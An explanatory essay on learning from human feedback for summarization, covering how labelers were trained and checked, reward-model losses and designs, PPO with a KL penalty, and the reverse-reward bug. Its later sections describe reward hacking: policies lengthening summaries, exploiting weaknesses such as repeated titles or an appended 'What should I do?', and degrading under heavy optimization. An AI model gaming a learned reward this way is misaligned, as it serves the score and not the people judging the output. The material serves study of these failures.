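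The researchers measured agreement after collecting the data. Two of them each judged 100 sets of four outputs that five labelers had already judged, both for TL;DR and for the task of continuing fiction cheerfully. The paper reports the results inconsistently. Its main text says researchers and labelers agreed 38% of the time on fiction and 46% on TL;DR, but the appendix table gives those rates for pairs of labelers. In the table, researchers and labelers agreed 44% of the time on fiction and 38% on TL;DR. The table is probably right, since it lists every kind of pair with a margin of error, and the researchers could easily have copied the wrong row into the text. If so, labelers on TL;DR agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. This could mean that the labelers shared their own standard, but the margins of error are wide enough for the gap to be chance.

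### What changed in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few labelers to do the same and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, being concise, and matching its style. They also include a glossary of Reddit slang. The researchers told labelers that there is no firm rule for weighing one quality against another, and that they would learn to do so from practice and feedback.

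For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the team recruited about 80 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. The contractors earned an hourly wage regardless of how many summaries they judged. New labelers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

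Labelers did the main work on a website that the team had built. Before seeing the post, they read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean, which the researchers call a "naive interpretation". This step exposed gaps in vague summaries that someone who has just read the post can easily fill without noticing. It also made it harder to choose a summary just by checking for copied sentences. Labelers then read the post and marked a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other.

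Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset with the full record of each comparison. In one comparison, a driver in the Netherlands describes a collision that pushed the car two to three meters across the road and asks how to get the other driver's speed investigated. A partly trained policy wrote that the accident "caused me 2-3m damage to my car", which misreports the distance as damage, and ended with a vague request for information. In the reference summary, the driver asks how to get an investigation into the damage. The labeler's notes were "Was the accident caused by driving fast" for the policy's summary and "Unclear what happened" for the reference. After reading the post, the labeler chose the reference, with a confidence of 8.

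Between 10 and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure how often labelers agreed and show them where they had differed. The researchers occasionally judged items too. Labelers could ask questions in a chat room, come to office hours, or discuss hard cases on video calls. The researchers fired the weakest performers and kept good labelers for the whole project.

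The researchers also worried that labeling standards would shift as people gained experience and new labelers joined. In most batches, they included comparisons between a supervised baseline's summaries and reference summaries, and tracked how often labelers preferred the baseline. Neither kind of summary changed, so a change in this rate would have meant that the labelers' standards had shifted. The rate stayed about the same throughout.

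The comparisons accumulated over four rounds of reward-model training, from about 10,800 in the first round to about 41,900, 47,100 and almost 65,000 in the next three. Each batch mixed summaries from several sources, including references, supervised baselines and policies trained on earlier reward models. The researchers chose the mix based on what seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. A little under a quarter of the comparisons in the final dataset involve a summary by a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

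The policies no longer learned to mostly copy the post. The researchers measured the share of a summary's word pairs that also appeared in the post in the same order. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, this share fell from 48.9% for the supervised baseline to 46.0% after human feedback. For the 1.3-billion-parameter models, it rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%.

Better labels may not be the only reason the 2020 policies did better. Those policies were also larger and started from a supervised baseline. In 2019, starting from a supervised baseline had already reduced copying on TL;DR from 71% to 6%, with labels from the old process. Neither project ran an experiment that changed only the labeling, so the clearest evidence that the new process worked is the agreement between labelers and researchers.

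### How often labelers and researchers agreed

Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between summaries from the smaller supervised baseline, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points respectively, so the difference is not statistically significant. Across all training comparisons, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was 73%. These figures exclude comparisons where either person had no preference, which makes agreement look somewhat higher.

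The 2019 figures come from choices among four summaries, where guessing gives 25% agreement instead of 50%. To put the two projects on roughly the same scale, one can subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

(observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the TL;DR figures, with the 2019 rates from the appendix table:

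| Who is compared | 2019 rate | 2019, adjusted | 2020 rate | 2020, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 69% | 0.37 |

The comparison is rough, because the summaries came from different models and only the 2020 figures exclude cases of indifference. The researchers seem to have found the task about equally difficult in both years, but the labelers went from far below the researchers' level of agreement to matching it. The 2020 labelers also agreed with the researchers more often than with one another, the reverse of 2019. Their remaining disagreements therefore seem to come more from individual mistakes and differences of opinion than from a shared standard of their own.

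Agreement depended heavily on which summaries were compared, ranging from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on two summaries by the same trained policy, to about 85%, for the best labelers on a baseline summary against a reference. Researchers agreed with one another 65 to 80% of the time when they worked separately, and about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons. Much of the disagreement seems to come from one person overlooking something or weighing it differently, although people may also defer to each other in a discussion.

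Some comparisons have no clear answer. In one post, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother, who left when she was 14. One summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses and about her bridal party. This covers more of the post, but she never mentions doubts about trying on dresses. The other says only that she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the situation. Four labelers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is harder than most.

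The researchers tried removing the weakest labels in several ways, and this generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still better to keep, and leaving out workers who agreed less with the researchers did not help. A labeler who is right 65% of the time still provides some information, and with enough data the errors average out, as long as they are unrelated to one another. The team had already dismissed its worst performers, so the result doesn't mean that screening labelers is pointless.

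The 2020 labelers still shared at least one preference, and averaging their judgments could not remove it. They tended to choose longer summaries, and according to OpenAI the policies responded by writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. Within a limit of 48 tokens, this is less harmful than wholesale copying because a longer summary can cover more of the post, but the policies learned it in the same way, from the labelers' preferences.

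### Who the labelers were

Twenty-one of Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, about a quarter of the group, filled in an anonymous survey. Of these, 62% were women and 38% men. About 43% described themselves as White and 24% as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and the rest came from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Two-thirds were under 40, none was 60 or older, and 86% had a university degree. Since the survey was voluntary, the makeup of the whole group may have been rather different.

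The labelers' backgrounds could affect what the reward model learned. About two-thirds of the TL;DR posts are about relationships, and people of different ages and cultures may disagree about which details of a breakup matter. The quality checks would not have corrected for this, because they measured how often labelers agreed with a small team of OpenAI researchers, whose judgments set the standard for the task, and the labelers who judged the final policies had learned the same standard.

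The process also took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a lot of the researchers' time. Some later projects have had language models make part of the judgments instead. Stiennon and colleagues consider their own judgments an acceptable standard for summaries, where people mostly agree about what is good. They think that for tasks where people disagree about how a model should behave, the groups it affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers.

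## Training a reward model on the judgments

A reward model takes a document and a summary and outputs one number. Training adjusts the model so that its numbers match people's judgments as closely as possible. Its usefulness depends on how well it scores summaries that nobody has judged, because each of Stiennon and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs produced a million new ones.

### Earlier learned scorers

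Researchers had fitted scoring formulas to human judgments before 2019. Peyrard and Gurevych (2018), in *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization*, used news summaries from two evaluation contests, each with more than 50 systems. Assessors had scored every summary for content and for overall quality. Peyrard and Gurevych described each summary with simple counts, such as how often its words occur in the source articles, how many words it shares with the title, and how much it repeats itself. They used linear regression to weight the counts so that the weighted sum came close to the human score. A search program then assembled summaries from the articles' sentences, recombined the best ones, and kept whatever scored highest.

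The formulas predicted human scores better than the baselines did, but they "behave badly under optimization". In one comparison, two annotators gave an average of 3.65 to summaries optimized for the predicted content score, and 4.03 to those of an established system not trained on human scores. The judged summaries were too similar to show how the formula should score unusual ones, so the search could find unusual summaries with undeservedly high scores. To prevent this, Peyrard and Gurevych generated summaries covering the full range of every count. They scored these with ROUGE-2, a crude measure but good enough to mark down bad summaries that no person had judged, and trained another formula on the results. Combining it with the formulas for content and overall quality raised the average rating to 4.09.

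Three of Böhm's co-authors had also worked on a learned reward that involved no human judgments. In *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, Gao, Meyer and colleagues (2019) trained a linear formula to predict ROUGE-1 plus twice ROUGE-2. ROUGE requires a reference summary, which a new document doesn't have. Because the formula estimated ROUGE from the document alone, they could train a separate small policy for each new set of articles in about 34 seconds. The formula's rankings of summaries correlated with ROUGE's at a ρ of 0.56 to 0.62, but even a perfect correlation would have reproduced ROUGE's faults. Böhm and colleagues kept the idea of a learned reward but trained it on human ratings.

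A third group combined existing metrics. In September 2019, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, blanked out names in an article to make questions and had a question-answering program look for the answers in the summary. This gave them two metrics: how well the program's answers matched the right ones, and how much probability it assigned to the right ones. They then fitted these metrics and ROUGE-L to human scores for readability and relevance on 50 samples from the study by Paulus and colleagues. The result was

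0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × answer confidence + 0.64 × answer accuracy,

which they used as a reward for reinforcement learning. With only three weights to learn, a small amount of data was enough. But such a formula can't detect a quality that all three metrics miss, and the ROUGE-L part still requires a reference summary.

### Three losses

In the formulas below, x is a document, y is a summary of it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The loss is the quantity that training minimizes.

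If people have rated the summaries, the simplest loss is the squared error. With h(x, y) for the average human rating, it is

L = average of (h(x, y) − r(x, y))²

over all rated summaries. Böhm and colleagues tried this loss first.

Comparisons need a different loss because they provide no number to aim at. The usual one first converts two scores into a probability that a person would choose summary A over summary B:

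P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and exp(z) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. The loss for one comparison, known as cross-entropy, is

L = −log P(chosen over rejected),

using the natural logarithm, and training minimizes its average over all comparisons.

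Suppose the reward model scores two summaries 1.2 and 0.4, and the labeler chose the first. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the labeler had chosen the second summary, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17. In either case, training raises the chosen summary's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model gave the labeler's choice. That factor is 0.31 when the model ranked the pair correctly and 0.69 when it did not. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect on training.

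The two losses can disagree about which model is better. Suppose people gave two summaries average ratings of 0.6 and 0.5, and two reward models scored them as follows:

| Scores | Order | Squared error | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | wrong | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 1.2 and 0.4 | right | 0.185 | 0.37 |

Squared error is lower for the first model, whose scores are close to both ratings but would train a policy to produce the worse summary. The pairwise loss is lower for the second model.

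Böhm and colleagues also tried the pairwise loss, turning the five rated summaries of each article into ten pairs and dropping ties. Stiennon and colleagues applied it directly to their labelers' comparisons. The labelers had also marked how confident they were, but the loss uses only their choices, so hesitant and confident choices count equally. The same loss is still used in *reward modeling*, the research institute Ai2's guide to training the reward model for its Tulu 3 assistant.

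The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each summary has a single level of quality, which people perceive with some random error. The four-to-three vote for the broader summary of the wedding-dress post over the more accurate one shows that this is a simplification. The loss on those seven votes is lowest when the broader summary scores log(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than the other. The votes could have been the same if the two summaries had been almost equally good and all seven labelers had been unsure, so one cannot tell from the scores whether the labelers valued different things or found the choice close.

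Ziegler and colleagues had labelers choose the best of four summaries, so they used a version of the loss for four options:

L = −log [exp(r(x, y_b)) / (exp(r(x, y₀)) + exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)) + exp(r(x, y₃)))],

where y₀ to y₃ are the four summaries and y_b is the one that the labeler chose. The fraction is called a softmax. With two summaries instead of four, the formula is identical to the pairwise loss. If the chosen summary scores 1.2 and the others 0.4 each, its probability is 0.43 and the loss 0.85, compared with 0.25 and 1.39 for a model that gives all four the same score. The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign. This must be a misprint, because minimizing the printed version would push the chosen summary's score down.

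### A small network on a frozen encoder

Böhm and colleagues used BERT to turn the article and the summary into separate lists of numbers, then trained a small network with one hidden layer to compute a score from both lists. BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so they passed longer articles through it in overlapping windows. Training BERT itself on so few ratings would have risked overfitting, or learning the quirks of the training examples instead of what they have in common. With the windows, it would also have required much more computation.

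They compared this design with two older encoders, CNN-RNN and PMeans-RNN, which start from vectors for single words. They also tried a formula that raises a summary's score if its sentences resemble the article's and lowers it if they resemble one another. The last row of the table shows the method of Peyrard and Gurevych, retrained on the same ratings. The results are averages over five rounds, each with a different fifth of the data held back for testing. G-Pre is the share of summaries a model identifies as good that people also rated as good.

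| Design | Encoder | ρ, squared error | ρ, pairwise loss | G-Pre, pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 | 0.556 |
| Small network | PMeans-RNN | 0.313 | 0.354 | 0.502 |
| Small network | CNN-RNN | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.481 |
| Similarity formula | CNN | 0.340 | 0.396 | 0.499 |
| Similarity formula | PMeans | 0.354 | 0.370 | 0.507 |
| Similarity formula | BERT | 0.266 | 0.325 | 0.485 |
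| Weighted counts | none | 0.177 | 0.175 | 0.268 |

The encoder mattered more than the loss. In the small network, replacing PMeans-RNN with BERT raised ρ by about 0.15, while the pairwise loss raised it by only 0.018 with BERT. The pairwise loss did better in all six neural designs, so its advantage is probably real, but the paper claims significance only over designs that don't combine the small network with BERT. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found the pairwise loss slightly but not significantly better than the alternatives on their ROUGE data.

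Without BERT, the learned rewards ranked summaries only a little better than ROUGE-1 (ρ = 0.290), though they did so without a reference summary. About 500 articles seem to be too few to learn from scratch what good writing looks like. BERT had already learned a lot about language from other text, so the model only had to learn from the ratings which of BERT's features mattered. The best model's Pearson correlation of 0.531 was still far below the 0.82 or more that a perfect metric could have reached on these ratings.

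The weighted counts did worse than ROUGE, but the test did not suit them because most of them measure content and the raters had judged only the language. The winning model receives the article as input, but training on these ratings did little to teach it to check the summary against the article. Its score therefore rewards a policy more for fluent writing than for accurate facts.

### A language model with a scalar head

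OpenAI's reward models are language models with a different last layer. A language model turns text into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the model with 6.7 billion parameters), and its last layer converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The researchers replaced that layer with a scalar head, which computes a single weighted sum of the list. The head starts with random weights, and the rest of the network starts with the language model's weights. Training then adjusts all of them.

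This differs from Böhm's design in two ways. Training on the comparisons can change how the network encodes the text, as well as how it uses that encoding. The network also processes the document and the summary as one continuous text, so it can relate a name in the summary to the sentence in the document where the name occurs. Böhm's network receives only two precomputed lists of numbers, in which such details may already be lost.

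Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from the pretrained GPT-2 model, while Stiennon and colleagues started theirs from their supervised baseline, which had already learned to write TL;DR summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also tried to use one network as both policy and reward model, hoping that each task would help with the other. This failed because they had two million summaries for training the policy but at most 60,000 labels for the reward model. To stay good at both tasks, the network needed many passes over the labels, which made it overfit.

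Both teams went through the comparisons only once. Stiennon and colleagues used batches of 64, so they updated the network only about a thousand times. With so little training, the order of the data and the head's random starting weights visibly affected the result, so they trained three to ten versions and kept the one that did best on separate comparisons. For this choice they used only labels above a confidence threshold, which they set for each labeler so that the researchers agreed with the remaining answers 80% of the time on average.

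The scores then need a zero point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not determine the overall level. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores to average zero on reference summaries, so a summary with a positive score is rated better than a typical reference. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to mean zero and variance one on the starting model's summaries. Without a fixed scale, the rewards could have jumped each time they retrained the reward model during a run.

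Neither adjustment makes scores comparable between documents. Labelers only compared summaries of the same post, so the loss would be the same if the model added 2 to the score of every summary of one post and nothing to those of another. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy doesn't control which post it gets. But it weakens a check by Stiennon and colleagues, who report that the reference summaries they filtered out of their data, mostly for being too short or too long, scored over 0.5 lower on average than those they kept. For two summaries of the same post, a gap of 0.5 means about a 62% chance that a labeler would choose the higher-scoring one. But these summaries belong to different posts, and the reward model also tends to give longer summaries higher scores, so the short ones would score lower in any case.

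### More comparisons and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of new comparisons in which the model scored the labeler's chosen summary higher. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

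Over the whole range, the average gain is about 3 points for eight times as much data and 11 points for an 80-fold increase in model size. At that rate, the 6.7-billion-parameter model should beat the 1.3-billion-parameter one by about 4 points. The actual gap was 5.0, 2.2 and 4.9 points on the three sets of Reddit summaries and 1.7 points on news articles.

Guessing gives 50%, and even the combined vote of several labelers reached only about 74%, so a gain of one or two points is a meaningful share of the usable range of about 25 points. The trend can't continue for many more doublings with labels this noisy.

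Doubling the data again to gain another 1.1 points would have taken thousands more hours of labelers' time, whereas doubling the model's size takes more computing power but no new labels. The number of labels needed also depends on the task. When Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue fiction cheerfully or descriptively, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000. A pretrained model can already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text, but judging a summary also requires checking whether it is accurate and covers the right points.

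### Testing with altered summaries

Stiennon and colleagues built pairs in which one summary should clearly be better and counted how often the reward model scored it higher, because overall accuracy doesn't show what the model bases its scores on. The figures are percentages, and random guessing would give 50.

| Should score higher | Should score lower | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
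| Original summary | The same with people's roles reversed | 93.1 | 97.4 |
| Post's first three sentences | The same, shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Three random sentences in order | The same, shuffled | 60.8 | 76.1 |
| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| Post's title | Title of a post from the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Post's title | Post's title repeated twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
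| Reference | Reference plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |
| Reference | Post's first three sentences | 63.0 | 56.4 |
| Reference | Post's first two sentences | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Reference | Three random sentences | 69.5 | 59.5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different figures for the reversed roles, 92.9% and 97.2%, without explaining the difference.

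ROUGE misses errors such as reversed roles, but the larger reward model gave summaries with reversed roles the lower score 97% of the time. It may not always have used the post to do this, since many reversals also produce sentences that are odd in themselves. The random titles are a better test of whether the model uses the post, because a title from another post is still good English. Both models nearly always gave these titles the lower score. They were less reliable on shuffled sentences, but some shuffles probably don't make a summary worse, so the ideal result is below 100%.

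All of these tests use obviously damaged text. A model that failed them would be useless as a reward, but passing them doesn't show that it can choose between two decent summaries. A policy that starts from a supervised baseline rarely writes about the wrong post, so penalizing that error would improve it little.

Bad summaries that get high scores are more dangerous, because a policy learns to produce whatever scores well. On about 42% of posts, the larger model scored the title written twice above the title written once. Labelers had probably never seen a summary that repeated itself in full, so the comparisons contained little or nothing to teach the model to penalize it. The smaller model did much better, so a model that is more accurate on ordinary summaries can still be less accurate on unusual ones.

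In the reverse case, the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model failed this test, scoring the altered version higher 66% of the time. Many of the training posts do ask for advice, so a closing question was often a sign of a good summary. The model seems to have learned to favor the question even when the post doesn't ask for anything. A policy could easily exploit this, because the question adds only a few tokens and fits at the end of any summary. The larger model made the mistake much less often, but still on about a quarter of the posts.

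Tests like these find only the weaknesses the researchers thought to look for. Reinforcement learning searches far more widely, and when the team optimized policies heavily against an earlier reward model, the summaries became worse. The percentages also don't show how large each error is. If a reward model scores 97 bad summaries just below the better alternatives and three far above them, it gets 97% on the test, but a policy could raise its reward a lot by learning to write more like the three.

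### Edits by people, and the bias toward length

For a test closer to normal use, labelers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labelers compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the edited version was preferred.

| Edits that made the summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
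| Shorter | 63.6 | 66.0 | 76.2 |
| Longer | 86.8 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| All edits | 81.2 | 83.7 | 85.6 |

The main text again has slightly different figures. They are 79.4%, 82.8% and 84.1% for all edits. For edits that shortened the summary, they are 62.6% for the larger model and 76.4% for people.

Small edits to a summary can change the reward model's score. In one summary, a labeler corrected "I don't like her" to "I still like her", which raised the score by 0.64. Another summary was about a friend who smashed the writer's phone when shown a picture of a tarantula. A labeler changed the loss of a good friend to the loss of a good phone, which was meant as an improvement but lowered the score by 0.64. The researchers drew seven examples at random from small edits that changed the score by more than 0.5, and this was the only one that changed it in the wrong direction.

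The edits are the best evidence that the reward model can guide a policy at the start of training, when the policy makes similarly small changes to ordinary summaries. They don't show how the score behaves after thousands of such changes in the same direction.

They also show a bias toward length. The larger model was as good as people at recognizing improvements that made a summary longer, but about 10 points worse when the improvement made it shorter. People also chose the longer edits more often, perhaps because adding a missing fact is usually a clearer improvement than cutting a phrase, but the difference was greater for the reward model. The averages imply that only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so the problem has little effect on the overall figure of 83.7%.

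Length may also explain some of the results with copied sentences. The larger model scored the reference above the post's first two sentences 74% of the time, but above the first three only 56% of the time. It scored three random sentences above the author's own summary on 40% of posts. The third sentence may sometimes add something important, but three random sentences are unlikely to have better content than the author's summary that often.

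The bias was smaller in ordinary comparisons. Given two summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised baseline, the larger reward model scored the longer one higher 60.3% of the time, while labelers chose it 56.9% of the time. The figures were 59.8% and 55.8% for the human-feedback policy, 64.7% and 62.4% for news articles, and almost equal for the smaller baseline. Part of this gap could come from labelers' random mistakes, rather than a fault in training. These mistakes pull the labelers' rate toward 50%, whereas a reward model always gives the same summary the same score and so follows a shared preference more consistently. A policy trained on that score is therefore rewarded more consistently for following the preference, and adding words is one of the easiest changes for it to learn.

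## Optimizing a summarizer against the learned reward

A reward model only scores summaries, so producing better ones also requires an optimizer, meaning any procedure that uses the scores to make high-scoring summaries more likely. All three projects used reinforcement learning, and Stiennon and colleagues also tried generating many summaries and keeping the one with the highest score.

### Selecting sentences

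NeuralTD, the extractive system of Böhm and colleagues, builds a summary one sentence at a time. A neural network, V, estimates how promising each possible draft is. To extend a draft d, the system picks a sentence s with probability

P(s) = exp(V(d + s)) / Σ exp(V(d + s′)),

where d + s is the draft with s added, and the sum runs over every sentence s′ that is not in the draft yet. If three sentences are left and would produce drafts with values of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The choice is random because V's early estimates are poor, so the system has to try some sentences that V undervalues.

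The reward model scores the summary only when the system stops adding sentences, because Böhm and colleagues assumed that the model could judge only complete summaries accurately. "TD" stands for temporal difference, a learning method that passes the final score back to earlier steps. It moves V's estimate for each draft toward its estimate for the next one, and the last estimate toward the actual reward.

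NeuralTD trains afresh for every article, and the resulting policy is of no use for any other.

The researchers also gave the system a bonus of 0.5 for each of the article's first three sentences that it selected. They chose this value in a pilot study by reading summaries produced with bonuses between 0.1 and 0.9. Selecting all three sentences earns 1.5. If the learned scores were on the scale of the pairwise loss, a gap of 1.5 between two summaries would mean that 82% of people would choose the better one. The bonus probably helped because the learned score was a weak guide to content. However, it also pushes the system toward lead-3, so NeuralTD's results don't come from the learned reward alone.

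ExtAbsRL, the abstractive system, has an extractor that selects sentences and an abstractor that rephrases them. In the original version, the extractor's reward for each sentence is its ROUGE-L score against the corresponding reference sentence, and at the end the extractor also gets a ROUGE-1 score for the whole summary. Böhm and colleagues replaced both with the learned reward. The reward for a sentence became the change in the draft's score when the sentence was added. If adding a sentence lowers the score from 0.7 to 0.6, the extractor gets −0.1.

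This design relies on scores for unfinished summaries, which NeuralTD's delayed reward avoids. It also still needs a reference summary to decide when to stop, which it does once its own summary is 1.2 times as long as the reference. The abstractor had learned to rephrase by ordinary supervised training, and reinforcement learning left it unchanged, so the learned reward could improve the choice of sentences but not correct errors in rephrasing them. This also means that the two versions of ExtAbsRL differ in little besides the extractor's reward, which makes them a fairly clean comparison of the learned reward with ROUGE.

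### Writing token by token with PPO

Both OpenAI projects trained their policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. In each episode, the policy generates a summary of a document, and the reward model scores the summary after the last token.

One score for a few dozen tokens doesn't show which tokens were good choices. Paulus and colleagues' algorithm gave every word of a summary the same credit. PPO instead uses a value network, which predicts the final reward from the document and the summary so far. If the prediction is 0.2 after ten tokens and 0.5 after eleven, the eleventh token gets credit for the 0.3 increase, plus a shrinking share of later changes. This credit is the token's advantage, A. A positive advantage means the summary went better than expected from that point, so training should make the token more probable.

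PPO also limits how much the policy can change at once. Let q be the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary. The algorithm maximizes the average of

min(q × A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip keeps q within the given range and ε is commonly 0.2. If a good token had a probability of 0.10, raising it to 0.12 improves this quantity, but raising it further gains nothing. The limit is useful because the advantages come from summaries by the old policy and become less reliable as the policy changes.

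Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million episodes, in batches of 512 summaries for the smaller model and 256 for the larger one. The algorithm made four passes over each batch before the policy generated a new one. Since PPO doesn't use reference summaries, the researchers could include posts whose summaries they had filtered out, for example for being too short. This increased the number of posts from 123,169 to 287,790, so each came up three or four times during training.

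Ziegler and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a fixed score of −1 for any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens. They added this rule because they cut summaries off at such a break before showing them to labelers.

### The KL penalty

PPO's clipping limits each step, but many small steps in one direction can still take the policy a long way. The further it goes, the less trustworthy the reward model's scores become. Both OpenAI teams therefore wanted a high average reward and a small KL divergence from the starting model, so they maximized

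average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, ρ).

Here π is the policy, ρ is the starting model, and β sets the price of moving away. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's summaries, of log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)), where π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the two models give to summary y of document x. The penalty can therefore go inside the average and apply to each summary separately, which gives the reward that PPO actually maximizes:

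R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

For instance, if the policy is 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the logarithm of that ratio is 3.0. With a β of 0.05, the summary's reward falls by 0.15.

The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues, trained with this β, ended 14 nats from its supervised baseline. Its average penalty was therefore 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, so moving that far was worthwhile only if it raised the average score by more than 0.7. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.7 between two summaries of a post means about a 67% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one. A distance of 14 nats means that the policy's summaries are typically about a million times as probable under the policy as under the baseline, which over 40 tokens is a factor of about 1.4 per token.

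At the same β, the penalty would be 12.5 for a policy 250 nats away, like one the team produced to study extreme optimization. No plausible improvement in a summary could raise the reward by that much, so a policy can end up that far away only if β is much lower.

### The best possible policy under the penalty

A short calculation gives the policy that maximizes the penalized reward. Since r = β log exp(r/β), one can rewrite R as

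R(x, y) = −β log[π(y|x) / (ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β))].

Let Z(x) be the sum of ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible summaries of x. Dividing by Z(x) turns these products into probabilities that add up to 1, and they define a policy

π\*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The average of R is then β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π\*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence has a minimum of zero, which it reaches only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

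This factor can be very large. If the starting model is equally likely to write either of two summaries and one scores 0.1 higher, the best policy at β = 0.05 writes the higher-scoring one about 7.4 (e²) times as often. With a difference of 0.5, the ratio is about 22,000. The same factor magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. When a labeler corrected the summary about the smashed phone, the reward model's score fell by 0.64. If the starting model had found both versions equally likely, the best policy would write the uncorrected version about 360,000 times as often as the corrected one.

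In practice, training usually ends before the policy gets that far. Ziegler and colleagues checked this on a task with a known reward, in which a 124-million-parameter model continued passages from books and a classifier scored how positive the text was. They estimated the best policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula. After two million episodes, the trained policies earned much less than this estimate at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A low β is therefore less extreme in practice than the formula suggests, because the length of training also limits optimization.

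### What the penalty does

The penalty has two parts:

−β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) = −β log π(y|x) + β log ρ(y|x).

The average of −log π(y|x) is the policy's entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many summaries. Without this part, training could concentrate the policy's probability on one high-scoring summary per document and stop finding better ones. The other part favors summaries to which the starting model assigns high probability, which keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

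In their fiction tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic, since labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive they were. When the researchers removed the penalty in the classifier experiment, one continuation began "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The words are positive enough, but the starting model would almost never have written them.

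A fixed β doesn't determine how far the policy moves. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and adjusted β during training:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the formula caps at 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At 9 nats, β falls by 1%. After 35 consecutive increases of 2%, β doubles. The researchers used this controller for the fiction tasks, with targets of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. For summarization they used a fixed β of 0.03 on TL;DR and 0.1 on CNN/DM.

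### The sign-flip bug

While rewriting some of their code, Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so that training on the cheerful-fiction task favored whatever scored lowest. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, because reversing the whole reward also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for moving away from the starting model. But the same bug reversed the penalty's sign as well, and the two errors canceled out. In effect, the policy maximized

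−r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

which favors the worst text that still reads naturally. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out only after it had finished. They suggest giving labelers something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker stop the assembly line.

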